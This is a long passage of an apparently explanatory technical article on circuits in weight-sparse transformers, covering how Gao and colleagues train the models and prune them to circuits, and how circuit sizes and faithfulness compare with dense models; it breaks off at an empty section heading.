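# Circuit size and faithfulness in weight-sparse language models trained from scratch

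## What a weight-sparse model is and what a circuit claim asserts

A weight-sparse language model is a neural network trained with most of its weights held at exactly zero. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what a network computes from its internal parts, train such models in the hope that fewer connections will make the computation easier to trace. In November 2025 Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, reported that small models trained this way at OpenAI solve simple Python-completion tasks using small sets of connected parts, called circuits, that a person can draw in full. Such a report contains several claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

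### Inside a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a vector (a list of numbers), whose coordinates are called residual channels. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so later layers can use what earlier layers wrote to a channel. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the last token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

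A layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The MLP block is a bank of neurons that processes each token separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual channels, applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, and adds multiples of the result back to the channels.

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a short vector called a query from the current token, and two more, a key and a value, from each token so far. It takes the dot product of the query with each key to score how relevant that token is, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to average the values, which contain the information it copies to the current token. Each coordinate of a query, key or value is called an attention channel.

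In an ordinary, dense model, almost every weight is nonzero. If the model has 2,048 residual channels, each neuron reads from and writes to all of them, which makes its connections very hard to trace. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the plain-language companion to the paper, points out that most neurons also seem to do many distinct jobs. Suppose one neuron responds both to closing brackets and to the word "return". An observer who sees it active can't tell which of the two matters for the prediction, and each of its thousands of connections might serve either. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a dense model approximates a much larger, untangled network by packing many concepts into the same neurons.

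Earlier work mostly accepted tangled representations and tried to untangle them after training, by learning a new set of coordinates in which only a few features are active at once and then tracing circuits between those features. Gao and colleagues object that a circuit found this way may reflect the chosen coordinates as well as the model's own mechanism. They instead discourage tangling during training. If a neuron can connect to only a few channels, the model has less room to spread one concept over many channels.

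### Training with most weights at zero

The models start from an architecture close to that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Most experiments use 8 layers, 2,048 residual channels and a context of 256 tokens. As usual for language models, they are trained to predict the next token. The training data is Python code generated by two of OpenAI's GPT-4-era base models. Of this code, 10 billion tokens are deliberately simple and repetitive, and 25 billion are meant to look more like Python in general.

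Each training step computes a gradient for every weight, and the optimiser, AdamW, updates every weight, including those at zero. The training code then keeps the largest entries in each matrix by absolute size and sets the rest to zero, so that every matrix has the same fraction of nonzero entries. Because zeroed weights still receive gradients, a later update can make one large enough to be kept, in which case another weight in the same matrix is set to zero. Both the set of nonzero weights and their values can therefore change throughout training.

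All weights may be nonzero at the start of training, and the permitted number falls linearly to the target over the first half. For the largest and sparsest models, Gao and colleagues found it better to extend the decline to 80% of training. They also keep a weight if zeroing it would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero values, to reduce the number of neurons that never activate. A bug in the schedule made the embeddings and biases go from dense to sparse in a small number of steps in the middle of training. The team left it in because fixing it seemed to make the models very slightly worse.

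At the end of training, the sparsest models keep about 1 weight in 1,000. The scaling experiments cover models with between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues also impose a milder limit on activations, the numbers the network computes on a given input. At each location, the model keeps roughly the largest quarter by absolute size and zeroes the others. "Sparse" here therefore refers mainly to connections. Mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network, count as dense in this terminology because nearly all their weights are nonzero.

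The sparsity limit does not apply to one component, a fully dense table that adjusts the score of every possible next token based only on the current token. The table is included so that the sparse weights don't have to store which token commonly follows which. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries, more than the nonzero budget of the sparsest models in the scaling experiments, so the quoted budgets evidently leave it out. This seems fairly harmless for judging circuits, because the interesting part of most of the tasks is distinguishing prompts that end in the same token, and the table makes the same adjustments for all such prompts.

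Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the training and inference compute of dense models of comparable capability. Much of this is due to hardware, because graphics chips get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered irregularly through a matrix break up the blocks. According to the paper, the units built for dense blocks on Nvidia's H100 chip deliver about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip delivers about 60 trillion. Code that skips the zeros was faster than dense computation only when under 1% of the weights were nonzero, and the team's training setup could not yet use it. They expect the gap to be permanent for this kind of sparsity, which rules out training a frontier model this way. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, lead author leogao (2025) says the main aim is a fully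 interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3.

### Nodes, edges and circuits

A circuit's size depends on how its parts are defined, and Gao and colleagues define them about as finely as the model's matrices allow. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, one residual channel as a particular block reads it, or one residual channel as a particular block writes to it. An edge is one nonzero weight connecting two nodes. The simplest possible MLP circuit, a neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel, has 3 nodes and 2 edges.

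Reads and writes count separately for each block, so if the attention blocks of two layers both write to the same residual channel, they add two nodes. A query channel and its matching key channel also count as two nodes, though neither is much use alone. The authors say that in retrospect they should have kept or dropped the two together.

A circuit is the set of nodes kept for a task, with the edges between them. The pruned model is the full model with every other node removed. Setting a removed node's activation to zero may give it an unusual value. Gao and colleagues instead freeze the activation at its average over the pretraining data, a procedure known as mean ablation. They keep the same nodes for all prompts in the task and all token positions. leogao presents this as an advantage, since the circuits do not have to be redrawn for each input, and adds that they go down to individual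 neurons and attention channels, where other circuits stop at whole heads or layers.

### Four claims about a circuit

A circuit claim is always relative to a task. The dominant methods pick one behaviour and work out what the components do on the inputs where it occurs (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*). Saying "this is the circuit for the task" can mean four different things.

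Sufficiency is the claim that the circuit still does the task when everything else is deleted. To test this, one runs the pruned model and measures its task loss, the average penalty for putting too little probability on the right answer.

The necessity claim is that the full model fails at the task when the circuit is deleted and the rest is left alone. This does not follow from sufficiency. If a model has two independent ways of closing a quotation, either would pass the sufficiency test, but neither would be necessary. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), on circuit discovery in language models, measures both sufficiency and necessity because other components may compensate when the circuit is removed. Testing a circuit and then everything except the circuit is now standard practice, according to *Query Circuits* (2025).

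Minimality is the claim that no smaller circuit reaches the same task loss. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) separates several grades of it. The weakest requires only that the circuit contain at least one component whose removal breaks it. A stronger grade requires that removing any single component break it, but removing several at once may still leave the circuit working. For example, if two nodes add +5 and −5 to the same channel, deleting either one ruins the output, but deleting both changes nothing. Only the strongest grade requires that no smaller circuit exist anywhere in the model. Gao and colleagues call their circuits "minimal", but their search is heuristic, and they report that it leaves behind some nodes with negligible effect on task loss, which they removed by hand from the circuits they read closely. Their circuit sizes are therefore best taken as upper limits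 on the minimum size.

Faithfulness is the claim that the circuit computes the answer the same way the full model does. The other three claims can be stated in terms of size and task performance, but faithfulness is about the mechanism, which is what people who want to understand the model care about.

Papers use these terms in different ways. The older standard, which Wang and colleagues set in 2022 and *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) restates, requires a circuit to be faithful, complete and minimal. But much of the work in that tradition calls a circuit faithful if performance survives when everything outside it is deleted, as *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) explains. That is sufficiency in the sense used above, and "complete" comes close to necessity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists faithfulness and sufficiency separately, but measures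 faithfulness by how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's. This is stricter than asking whether the circuit gets the answer right, but it still compares only outputs, and two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs on every prompt tested.

### A circuit that passes and is still wrong

A three-node network is enough to show the gap. Suppose a prompt contains two quoted strings, and the model must predict which kind of quotation mark opened the first. Node A is +1 if the first string uses double quotes and −1 if it uses single quotes. Node B encodes the second string in the same way. Node N computes 2A − B, and the model answers "double" when N is positive and "single" when N is negative. Deleting a node means fixing it at its average over the reference data, which is zero for all three nodes because both kinds of quote are equally common.

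If the task includes only prompts in which the two strings use different quotes, pruning deletes A and returns a circuit made of B and N, which leaves N = −B.

| First string | Second string | In the task? | Full model, 2A − B | Circuit, −B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| double | single | yes | +3 (double) | +1 (double) |
| single | double | yes | −3 (single) | −1 (single) |
| double | double | no | +1 (double) | −1 (single) |
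| single | single | no | −1 (single) | +1 (double) |

The circuit is sufficient, since it gets every task prompt right. It is necessary, since deleting B and N from the full model leaves the output stuck at zero, with no preference for either answer. It is also minimal, because neither B nor N can do the task alone. But it is not faithful, because the full model's answer always follows the first string, while the circuit uses the second string and outputs the opposite. The circuit's method works only because of how the task was written.

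The necessity test missed this because every route to the answer passes through N, so any circuit containing N would have passed. Deleting B alone does no damage, because N becomes 2A, which is right on all four rows. The pair A and N would have been just as small and just as accurate on the task, and would also have given the right answer outside it.

Circuits found in trained models can also do the task without matching the model's behavior. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, which studies whole attention heads, reports a circuit of 189 heads that did better alone than the full model did, with a margin of +0.89 against +0.55 on one version of the task. This is excellent evidence that the circuit is sufficient for the task, but the circuit is an incomplete description of what the model does, because something outside it was holding the full model back.

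### What Gao and colleagues reported

OpenAI released *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* on 13 November 2025, and it appeared as a preprint on arXiv that month. The numbers in the main text are the same in both versions. The preprint adds one finding, that feeding in a very long list can make dense models of similar capability miscount brackets, as it does the sparse model. ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper for 2026, and the conference record has the preprint's abstract and a lay summary. The weights and pruned circuits are public. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* packages one of the models, which has 0.4 billion parameters counting the zeros, for anyone to download and run.

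Gao and colleagues found that circuits for 20 hand-written Python tasks were roughly 16 times smaller in a weight-sparse model than in a dense model with the same pretraining loss (the average error on general code, which they use as the measure of capability). They found the circuits sufficient and necessary under mean ablation. Making a model wider while holding its number of nonzero weights fixed made it more capable and its circuits smaller, though they have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They read three circuits by hand, one of which closes a quotation with 12 nodes and 9 edges. They write in one passage that mean ablation verifies that the circuits faithfully implement the model's computations, but in an appendix they describe the work as an advance on earlier circuits that is "by no means maximally faithful". In a 2026 replication,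 *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori mostly reproduced the small circuits but found several that do not match what the full model does.

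## Choosing a task and pruning the model down to a circuit

The small circuits and the mismatches that Drori found come from the same procedure. Researchers write prompts that isolate one behaviour, decide how well a circuit must perform on them, and run an optimiser that deletes as much of the model as it can while keeping performance at or above that level. Their choices affect how small the circuit is and how much they can infer from its size.

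### Twenty choices between two tokens

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks by hand. Each prompt is Python code that stops where one of two continuations should come next.

In `single_double_quote`, the prompt opens a string just after a round bracket, as in `print("` or `print('`, and the model must close it with `")` or `')`. The two versions of a prompt differ only in the opening token. The team treats the bracket and quotation mark as a unit because the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, always keeps these pairs together but may split or merge a bare quotation mark in several ways.

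In `bracket_counting`, the prompt ends inside a list, and the model must close it with `]` if the list is flat or `]]` if it is nested. A lone `]` is unlikely to be right in a nested list even if another row follows, because this tokenizer combines the bracket and comma that end such a row into a single token.

In `set_or_string`, an early line creates a variable as either a set or a string. The variable's name appears again some lines later, and the model must continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string. The name changes from one pair of prompts to the next, so the model has to connect the second appearance to the first. An easier variant, `set_or_string_fixedvarname`, always uses the same name.

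Other tasks include predicting `in` or a colon depending on whether a loop began with `for` or `while`, choosing read or write mode for opening a file based on its name, and choosing `enumerate` or `range` depending on how many variables a loop has. The 20 tasks overlap, so an average over them is not an average over 20 independent behaviours. Two tasks differ only in the variable name, two others both depend on telling an `if` condition from an assignment, and at least six involve deciding whether a colon comes next.

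The team wanted simple, unambiguous tasks, and in most of them one or two details earlier in the prompt determine the answer. One would most expect to find small circuits for behaviours like these, so they seem a reasonable place to start. But results on them provide little evidence about behaviours that depend on many weak cues at once, and Gao and colleagues say they don't know how the method would scale to harder tasks.

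### What a loss of 0.15 requires

The loss on a single prompt is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct token. The task loss is the average of this over all prompts, and the default target is 0.15. At that target, the geometric mean of *p* is e^−0.15, or about 0.86. A model that gives each of the two answers a probability of 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

A circuit can't reach the target by always favouring the same token, because the prompts come in pairs, with one prompt for each answer. If it always gave the double quote a probability of 0.86, its loss would be 0.15 on half the prompts and 1.97 on the other half. The average, 1.06, is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving both answers a probability of 0.5.

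Circuits with the same average loss can still differ in how many prompts they get wrong. A circuit that gives the right answer a probability of 0.86 on every prompt has an average loss of 0.15, and so does one that gives it 0.99 on nine prompts in ten and only 0.24 on the tenth. The second circuit gets a tenth of the prompts wrong. If those prompts have something in common, such as a long gap between the opening and closing quotation marks, the circuit is probably missing part of the mechanism. Each wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.69, so a circuit that meets the target of 0.15 could get up to about 22% of prompts wrong.

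The target loss also doesn't depend on the full model's loss. If the full model has a loss of 0.01 (a probability of 0.99), a circuit with a loss of 0.15 leaves out something that the full model has, and so does a drawing of that circuit. Gao and colleagues also ran the search with other targets, and their plots go from 0.5 (a probability of 0.61) down to 0.002 (0.998). They report that they can make a circuit as accurate as they like by allowing more edges, so a circuit's size means very little unless the target loss is given with it.

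### Two tokens or the whole vocabulary

Whether a circuit meets the target loss of 0.15 also depends on which tokens the loss calculation includes. Suppose a pruned model assigns a probability of 0.43 to the right closing quote, 0.07 to the wrong one and the remaining 0.50 to other tokens. Over the whole vocabulary, its loss is −ln 0.43, or 0.84. If only the two quotes count and their probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the right quote gets 0.43 / 0.50 = 0.86 and the loss is 0.15.

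Whole-vocabulary scoring is stricter than two-token scoring, since rescaling the probabilities over two tokens can only raise the probability of the right answer. With whole-vocabulary scoring, the circuit has to predict both that a closing quote comes next and which quote it is. Two-token scoring only requires the second part, so it will tend to give smaller circuits that explain less.

Drori used both measures in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. In his pronoun task, with prompts such as "when leo ran to the beach, he", he scored the final word against the whole vocabulary. In a harder task with two names ("when leo went to the shop, mia urged him"), he compared only "him" and "her". In a third task, where the model predicts whether a sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark, he compared only the two marks. For this task, he kept only sentences for which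 a dense model gave the right mark a probability above 0.3 across the whole vocabulary and above 0.8 between the two marks. These cut-offs correspond to losses of 1.20 and 0.22, so a sentence near both would be far above the 0.15 target on the first measure and close to it on the second.

It is unclear which measure Gao and colleagues used. They call the tasks binary and say the model has to choose between two completions, which suggests two-token scoring, but they define the loss only as the task's cross-entropy, which fits either measure. The released code doesn't settle the question. OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models* provides code for running the models and browsing finished circuits, but apparently not for pruning, since Drori lists the pruning algorithm among the things his own code adds.

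Gao and colleagues also don't report scoring the finished circuits on held-out prompts, which the search never used. According to the notes with the release, two of the more recent pruning runs lasted 32 and 48 epochs. An epoch is normally one pass through a fixed dataset, so the search probably used the same prompts many times. With tens of thousands of keep-or-delete decisions to adjust, it could in principle have fitted chance features of those prompts, and a held-out score would have been an easy way to rule this out. However, the circuit that used the wrong string in the three-node example above would have passed a held-out test too, as long as the new prompts followed the same template.

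### From masks to kept nodes

The pruning algorithm starts by giving every node a mask that either keeps or deletes it. Gao and colleagues place masks just after the normalisation step at the start of each attention and MLP block, to cover the residual channels that the block reads. They place masks at the end of each block, just before its result is added to the residual channels, to cover the writes. They also mask the MLP neurons after their nonlinear function, and the query, key and value channels. An 8-layer model with 2,048 residual channels has 65,536 masks for the reads and writes alone.

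Some parts of the model have no mask, including the table that adjusts the next token's score based on the current token. This table stays in every pruned model and doesn't add to the node count. That could matter for `else_elif`, where the model must predict a colon after `else` but not after `elif`. If the prompts end on those keywords, which the description doesn't specify, the model could get the answer from the table with almost no circuit.

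Each mask covers all prompts and token positions, so a neuron that matters only at the opening quotation mark also stays active at every other token, and the circuit has to work despite the neuron's effects there. Finding such a circuit is harder than finding a separate one for each prompt.

Behind each mask is an adjustable number, τ, which the algorithm confines to the range from −1 to 1. If τ is above zero, the mask *m* is 1 and the node keeps its activation *x*. Otherwise *m* is 0 and the node takes its average value x̄ (the usual choice here; other replacement values are possible). In a formula:

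activation used = *m*·*x* + (1 − *m*)·x̄

The values of τ start around 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Practically every node is therefore in the circuit at first, and the search works by removing nodes.

### Learning through a step function

The team trains the masks by gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter according to how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. This doesn't work directly with a step function. Moving τ from 0.10 to 0.11 leaves the node switched on and the loss unchanged, so the true gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist.

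Gao and colleagues get around this with a surrogate gradient. The masks are exactly 0 or 1 when the model computes its prediction, but when the training code computes the gradients, it replaces the slope of the step with the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. At the initial setting, the sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at τ = 0 and still about 0.20 at the ends of the allowed range, so a node well away from the threshold, even a deleted one, gets nearly as strong a signal as one right next to it. For a deleted node, the signal roughly estimates whether restoring it would lower the loss, and enough steps in that direction will bring it back.

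The estimate is biased, as the team acknowledges, because it is computed from a curve that the model never uses. It also uses the effect of a small change to predict the effect of switching a node fully on or off, and this prediction can be wrong when a node's effect depends on which other nodes are present.

### The price of a node

The quantity that the search minimises is

total = task loss + *c* × *k*

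where *k* is the number of kept nodes and *c* is a coefficient that sets the price of each one. The second term pushes every τ downwards, and a node survives if its effect on the task loss pushes back harder.

Two hypothetical circuits for the same task illustrate how much depends on *c*. One has 12 nodes and a loss of 0.15, and the other has 200 nodes and a loss of 0.12.

| Circuit | Task loss | Total at *c* = 0.0001 | Total at *c* = 0.001 |
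|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nodes | 0.15 | 0.15 + 0.0012 = 0.1512 | 0.15 + 0.012 = 0.162 |
| 200 nodes | 0.12 | 0.12 + 0.020 = 0.140 | 0.12 + 0.200 = 0.320 |

The 200-node circuit has the lower total at the smaller value of *c*, and the 12-node circuit has the lower total at the larger value. The extra 188 nodes reduce the loss by 0.03, or about 0.00016 each, so the switch happens when *c* passes 0.00016. Neither the model nor the task determines what *c* should be. Gao and colleagues start from 0.0001 and let an automatic tuner adjust it.

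Each training step uses 64 pairs of prompts, or 128 sequences of up to 256 tokens. The optimiser is again AdamW, with a learning rate that declines linearly. The team says the learning rate has no warm-up, but its table of initial settings lists a warm-up lasting 5% of the run, so it is unclear which is right.

### Meeting the target exactly

The optimiser usually doesn't stop at a loss of exactly 0.15, so Gao and colleagues finish with a bisection over the circuit size *k*. They test a size, check whether the loss is above or below the target, and halve the remaining range until they find the size that just meets it. Presumably they rank the nodes by τ and keep the top *k*, though they don't say so. The final size is sometimes very different from the number of nodes left on after training.

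The penalty *c* therefore affects the final size only indirectly, by influencing which nodes rank near the top of the list. The target loss then determines how many nodes to keep, starting from the top. Bisection also relies on the loss falling steadily as nodes are added back. If adding node 40 raises the loss and adding node 41 lowers it again, the loss may cross the target more than once, and bisection will find one crossing without checking for an earlier one.

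In the last step, the team used 16 steps of the standard optimiser L-BFGS to fit a scale and a shift to the final logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities. They did this because they found that pruned models were often badly calibrated, meaning that their probabilities were too high or too low for how often they were right.

Scaling the logits can greatly reduce a circuit's loss. For example, a circuit might get every prompt right, but with a margin of only 0.5 between the two logits. Its probability on the right answer would be 0.62 and its loss 0.47, well above the target. Multiplying the logits by 4 would raise the margin to 2 and the probability to 0.88, and lower the loss to 0.13, which meets the target without adding any nodes. The scale factor replaces whatever part of the full model supplied the extra confidence, though one can defend scaling on the grounds that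 the circuit had already picked the right answer.

When Gao and colleagues worked through the bracket-counting circuit by hand, they found that deleting the final MLP block made the loss worse. They could delete it safely if they also rescaled one of the residual channels it reads. They describe the rescaling as equivalent to the scale and shift that pruning applies to the logits. Such an adjustment can therefore replace a whole block, at least when the block mostly amplifies a signal that is already there.

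The shift is harder to assess. Adding the same number to every logit has no effect, because it cancels when softmax converts the logits to probabilities. The shift matters only if it differs between tokens, and it could then change which answer has the higher logit or raise both answers above the rest of the vocabulary. The team says it is unclear whether the recalibration is principled in general.

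Not every released circuit seems to have been through this step, either. OpenAI lists four batches of pruning runs. Two used older, unpublished versions of the algorithm, one of which pruned to a fixed number of nodes instead of a target loss. The other two used the published version, but OpenAI mentions logit scaling for only one of them. Anyone comparing sizes across the released circuits should check which batch each one came from.

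### 256 attempts per circuit

The algorithm has eight settings, including the penalty *c*, the learning rate and the starting values of τ. Good values differ between models and tasks, so Gao and colleagues retune them for every combination with CARBS, an automatic tuner that tests settings and uses the results to find better ones. They run 32 rounds of 8 parallel pruning jobs, or 256 attempts per circuit and 5,120 for all 20 tasks on one model. One batch in the release had 768 attempts per circuit.

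The team reports that the first rounds of tuning generally give poor results, and that the results improve dramatically towards the end. Someone who tried the method once with the initial settings could easily conclude that the model had no small circuit. The team retunes the settings for every model, including the dense models in the comparison, so the sparse models' advantage isn't simply due to settings that suit them.

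### Why the result is an upper bound

A successful pruning run proves that a circuit of a given size exists, so the reported sizes are upper limits on the minimum. Proving that 12 nodes is the minimum for a task would require ruling out every smaller set. An 8-layer model has 65,536 read and write masks, which give more than 10^45 ways to choose 11 nodes, even without counting neurons or attention channels. These are too many to check individually, so a proof would need an argument about the model's structure, and nobody has offered one for these circuits.

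The team removed leftover nodes by hand, which is direct evidence that the search doesn't reach the smallest possible circuit. This clean-up was part of about a day of a researcher's work on each of the three circuits they examined. The string-closing circuit's 12 nodes are therefore the result of pruning plus manual work, so its size isn't comparable to sizes that come straight from the algorithm.

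The search can also miss the target even when a circuit that meets it exists. When Drori ran one of his tasks with 100 random seeds and otherwise identical settings, only 77 runs got below the target of 0.15. The minimum circuit size also depends on what replaces the deleted parts. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, used a different replacement value from earlier methods and found smaller circuits with lower loss.

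The search may not find the smallest circuit, so each measured size is only an upper bound on the minimum. This matters little for a single circuit, since a smaller one would only strengthen the result. It matters more for the 16-fold gap between sparse and dense models, because the true ratio could be smaller or larger than the measured one. If the search returned circuits twice the minimum size in the sparse model and four times the minimum in the dense one, a measured ratio of 16 would correspond to a true ratio of 8. If it did worse on the sparse model than on the dense one, the true ratio would be above 16. Giving both models the same number of attempts makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't guarantee that the search gets equally close to the minimum in each.

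### Better than ranking nodes by attribution

Attribution is a way to choose nodes that takes less compute than learning a mask. It computes the gradient of the task loss once, uses it to estimate how much deleting each node would change the loss, and keeps the nodes with the largest estimates. Gao and colleagues found that their learned masks gave much smaller circuits than attribution at every target loss.

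The likely reason is that attribution scores each node with the rest of the model intact. If two nodes do the same job, deleting either one may change very little, so both get low scores, and a circuit that omits both fails. If two nodes cancel each other out, both may get high scores although the circuit needs neither. Learned masks avoid some of these errors because the search repeatedly re-estimates each node's value given which other nodes are currently active.

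This is good evidence that the learned search is worth using if the aim is a small circuit. It is much less clear whether it is also better at finding the mechanism that the full model uses. A method that directly minimises task loss will take any combination of nodes that gives the right answers, even one that the full model doesn't rely on. For roughly this reason, Drori expects attribution graphs, which trace how much each feature contributes to a given prediction, to be more faithful than his pruned circuits. He hasn't tested this, but says that someone should.

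### Earlier mask-learning methods

Learning masks by gradient descent predates weight-sparse models. *Low-complexity probing via finding subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) did it, and Gao and colleagues cite that paper as the basis for deleting a subset of nodes at all token positions. The earlier work applied fine-grained masks to dense models, and the resulting circuits were too large to interpret directly. It also used a smooth approximation to the step function, so a mask could be partly open during training. Gao and colleagues tried a similar smooth method for pruning and found it no better than the hard step. They report this in one sentence with no figures, so it is weak evidence about which is better in general. The difference between the models is probably more important, since no mask can untangle the connections in a dense network.

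Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues put masks on edges instead of nodes in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024). In a normal transformer, each component reads the sum of everything written before it, so blocking an earlier component blocks it for every later component. Edge Pruning keeps each component's output separate and gives every later component its own mask over those outputs. The masks vary continuously between 0 and 1 during the search. According to the notes on the code, *Edge Pruning*, the program rounds them to 0 or 1 at the end. In a case study comparing two ways of prompting a large model, the method found circuits that left out more than 99.96% of the edges and still matched the full model's performance.

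An edge in that work connects whole components such as attention heads, so even a very sparse circuit does not show what happens inside each head. An edge in a weight-sparse model is a single weight, so masking edges would take one decision per nonzero weight, or about a million even for the sparsest models in the scaling experiments. Gao and colleagues pruned nodes instead because the computation was simpler, but they say that pruning edges directly would be ideal.

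The search penalizes the number of nodes, but the main reported measure of circuit size is the number of edges. Once a node is in the circuit, every nonzero weight between it and the other kept nodes is included, whether or not the task needs it. The search would therefore prefer a circuit with 11 nodes and 20 edges to one with 12 nodes and 9 edges at the same loss, even though the first is larger by the reported measure. The problem should be more serious in dense models, where almost every possible connection between kept nodes exists. If 10 neurons all read from the same 10 channels and write to another 10, they add 200 edges, and node pruning can't remove any of them without removing a node.

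## Counting nodes and edges and comparing with dense models

The main size result in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* is that circuits in the weight-sparse model have about 16 times fewer edges than circuits for the same tasks in a dense model. A sparse model has few connections by construction, so part of this gap might appear even if its circuits had as many nodes as the dense model's.

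### Two models with the same pretraining loss

A weak model may have small circuits because it doesn't do much with a prompt. To guard against this, Gao and colleagues compared a dense model and a sparse model with the same pretraining loss. They pruned both for every task at a range of target losses and averaged the circuit sizes across tasks. The sparse model's circuits are roughly 16 times smaller at any given task loss, so the ratio doesn't depend much on the choice of 0.15 as the default target.

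Matching on pretraining loss seems reasonable. Gao and colleagues also compared losses on individual tokens and found that sparse and dense models' losses were strongly correlated, about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random seeds. But two models with the same average loss on general code can differ in skill on 20 narrow tasks. The plot also shows only one pair of models, so it's hard to tell how much the ratio would change with another pair.

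The average is a geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* sizes. For three circuits with 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100 and the ordinary mean is 370. Using the geometric mean stops one task with a huge circuit from dominating the result. The overall ratio is therefore the geometric mean of the 20 separate ratios, which could be very uneven. If sparse training made no difference on five tasks and shrank the circuits 40-fold on the other fifteen, the overall ratio would still be about 16. Gao and colleagues don't report the ratio for each task.

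The average circuit is much larger than the ones they draw. The string-closing circuit has 9 edges, but in their plot of sparse models of different sizes, the axis for average circuit size runs from 512 to 4,096. For close study, they chose circuits that looked simple and then cleaned them up by hand. So the 16-fold ratio mostly reflects circuits with hundreds or thousands of edges, which nobody has described in full.

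### Circuit size against capability

That second plot shows how circuit size changes with the size and sparsity of the model. It has pretraining loss on one axis and average circuit size on the other, for models with roughly 10 million to 1 billion weights, including zeros. Lower is better on both axes. Gao and colleagues call the set of models that no other model beats on both axes the capability-interpretability frontier.

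For a fixed total number of weights, allowing fewer of them to be nonzero makes circuits smaller but worsens pretraining loss. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both.

Gao and colleagues attribute the benefit of width to greater freedom in where the nonzero weights can go. Doubling a model's width quadruples the number of positions in each weight matrix where training can place the same number of nonzero weights. The number of neurons doubles, so the average neuron has half as many connections. The wider model can do everything the narrower one can, since it could leave the extra neurons unused.

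Training for longer doesn't help in the same way. More training tokens lower the pretraining loss but generally make the pruned circuits larger. Gao and colleagues generally saw no improvement in the frontier from a bigger token budget, and they don't say why. This complicates comparisons at equal pretraining loss, because a small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly can reach the same loss with circuits of different sizes.

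They also varied how many activations could be nonzero at once. Some activation sparsity improved the frontier, but too much made it worse.

Gao and colleagues also tested simplicity by replacing every node's activation with a step function, which can take only two values, and measuring how much the task loss rose. A node that still works under this restriction is easier to explain, since one only has to say when it is on and when it is off. The results were noisy, but wider models generally did better, as they did on circuit size. Models with more nonzero weights also generally did better, even though they have larger circuits, so the two measures imply opposite changes to the number of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues themselves call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability.

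According to the paper, numbers in different plots are hard to compare because its many experiments ran at different times with slightly different settings. For example, some of the smaller models were trained only on the simple and repetitive part of the training data. Loss on easy code is presumably lower, so such a model could look more capable than one trained on the full mix. It would be a mistake to place the dense model from the 16-fold comparison on the frontier plot, even though both plots show edges.

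### What an edge count measures

Suppose a circuit has four neurons, three residual channels that they read from and three that they write to, or 10 nodes in total. In a dense model, every neuron connects to all six channels, so there are 12 edges going in and 12 coming out, or 24 in total. If each neuron has only one input and one output, there are 8 edges, a third as many, but still 10 nodes.

This saving makes the circuit easier to interpret, because a person can describe in a sentence what a neuron with one input does, while a neuron with three inputs responds to a weighted mixture of them. But a person reading either circuit still has to understand the same 10 nodes, which the edge count does not show.

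In a larger circuit, sparser wiring can produce a much bigger gap. Each hypothetical circuit below occupies one MLP block, and both sparse circuits have one sixteenth as many edges as the dense one.

| Circuit | Channels read | Neurons | Channels written | Nodes | Edges per neuron | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 64 | 64 | 64 | 192 | 128 | 8,192 |
| Sparse, with the same nodes | 64 | 64 | 64 | 192 | 8 | 512 |
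| Sparse, with fewer nodes | 16 | 16 | 16 | 48 | 32 | 512 |

In the second row, the whole ratio comes from differences in wiring. In the third, the neurons connect to every channel in the circuit, as they do in the dense model, so the ratio comes entirely from having a quarter as many nodes.

The third row is also roughly the best case for sparse training. If the circuits spread over the layers and blocks in similar proportions, the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of nodes. A dense circuit has nearly all of its possible connections and a sparse circuit can't have more than all of them, so 16 times fewer edges implies at most √16 = 4 times fewer nodes. The sparse circuits could also have as many nodes as the dense ones, or more, if they have a small enough fraction of their possible connections.

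Node counts for the two models would show where in this range the result falls. Gao and colleagues don't give them for the dense model, but it should be possible to get the sparse model's counts from the released circuits.

The benefit of width is ambiguous in the same way. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has fewer connections per neuron, so its circuits could have fewer edges but just as many nodes, or even more. For example, if a neuron with four inputs splits into two neurons with two inputs each, the number of input edges stays at four while the number of neurons doubles.

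I would guess that the true reduction in nodes is much less than fourfold, but the edge counts are consistent with either end of the range.

### Fewer weights in the same nodes

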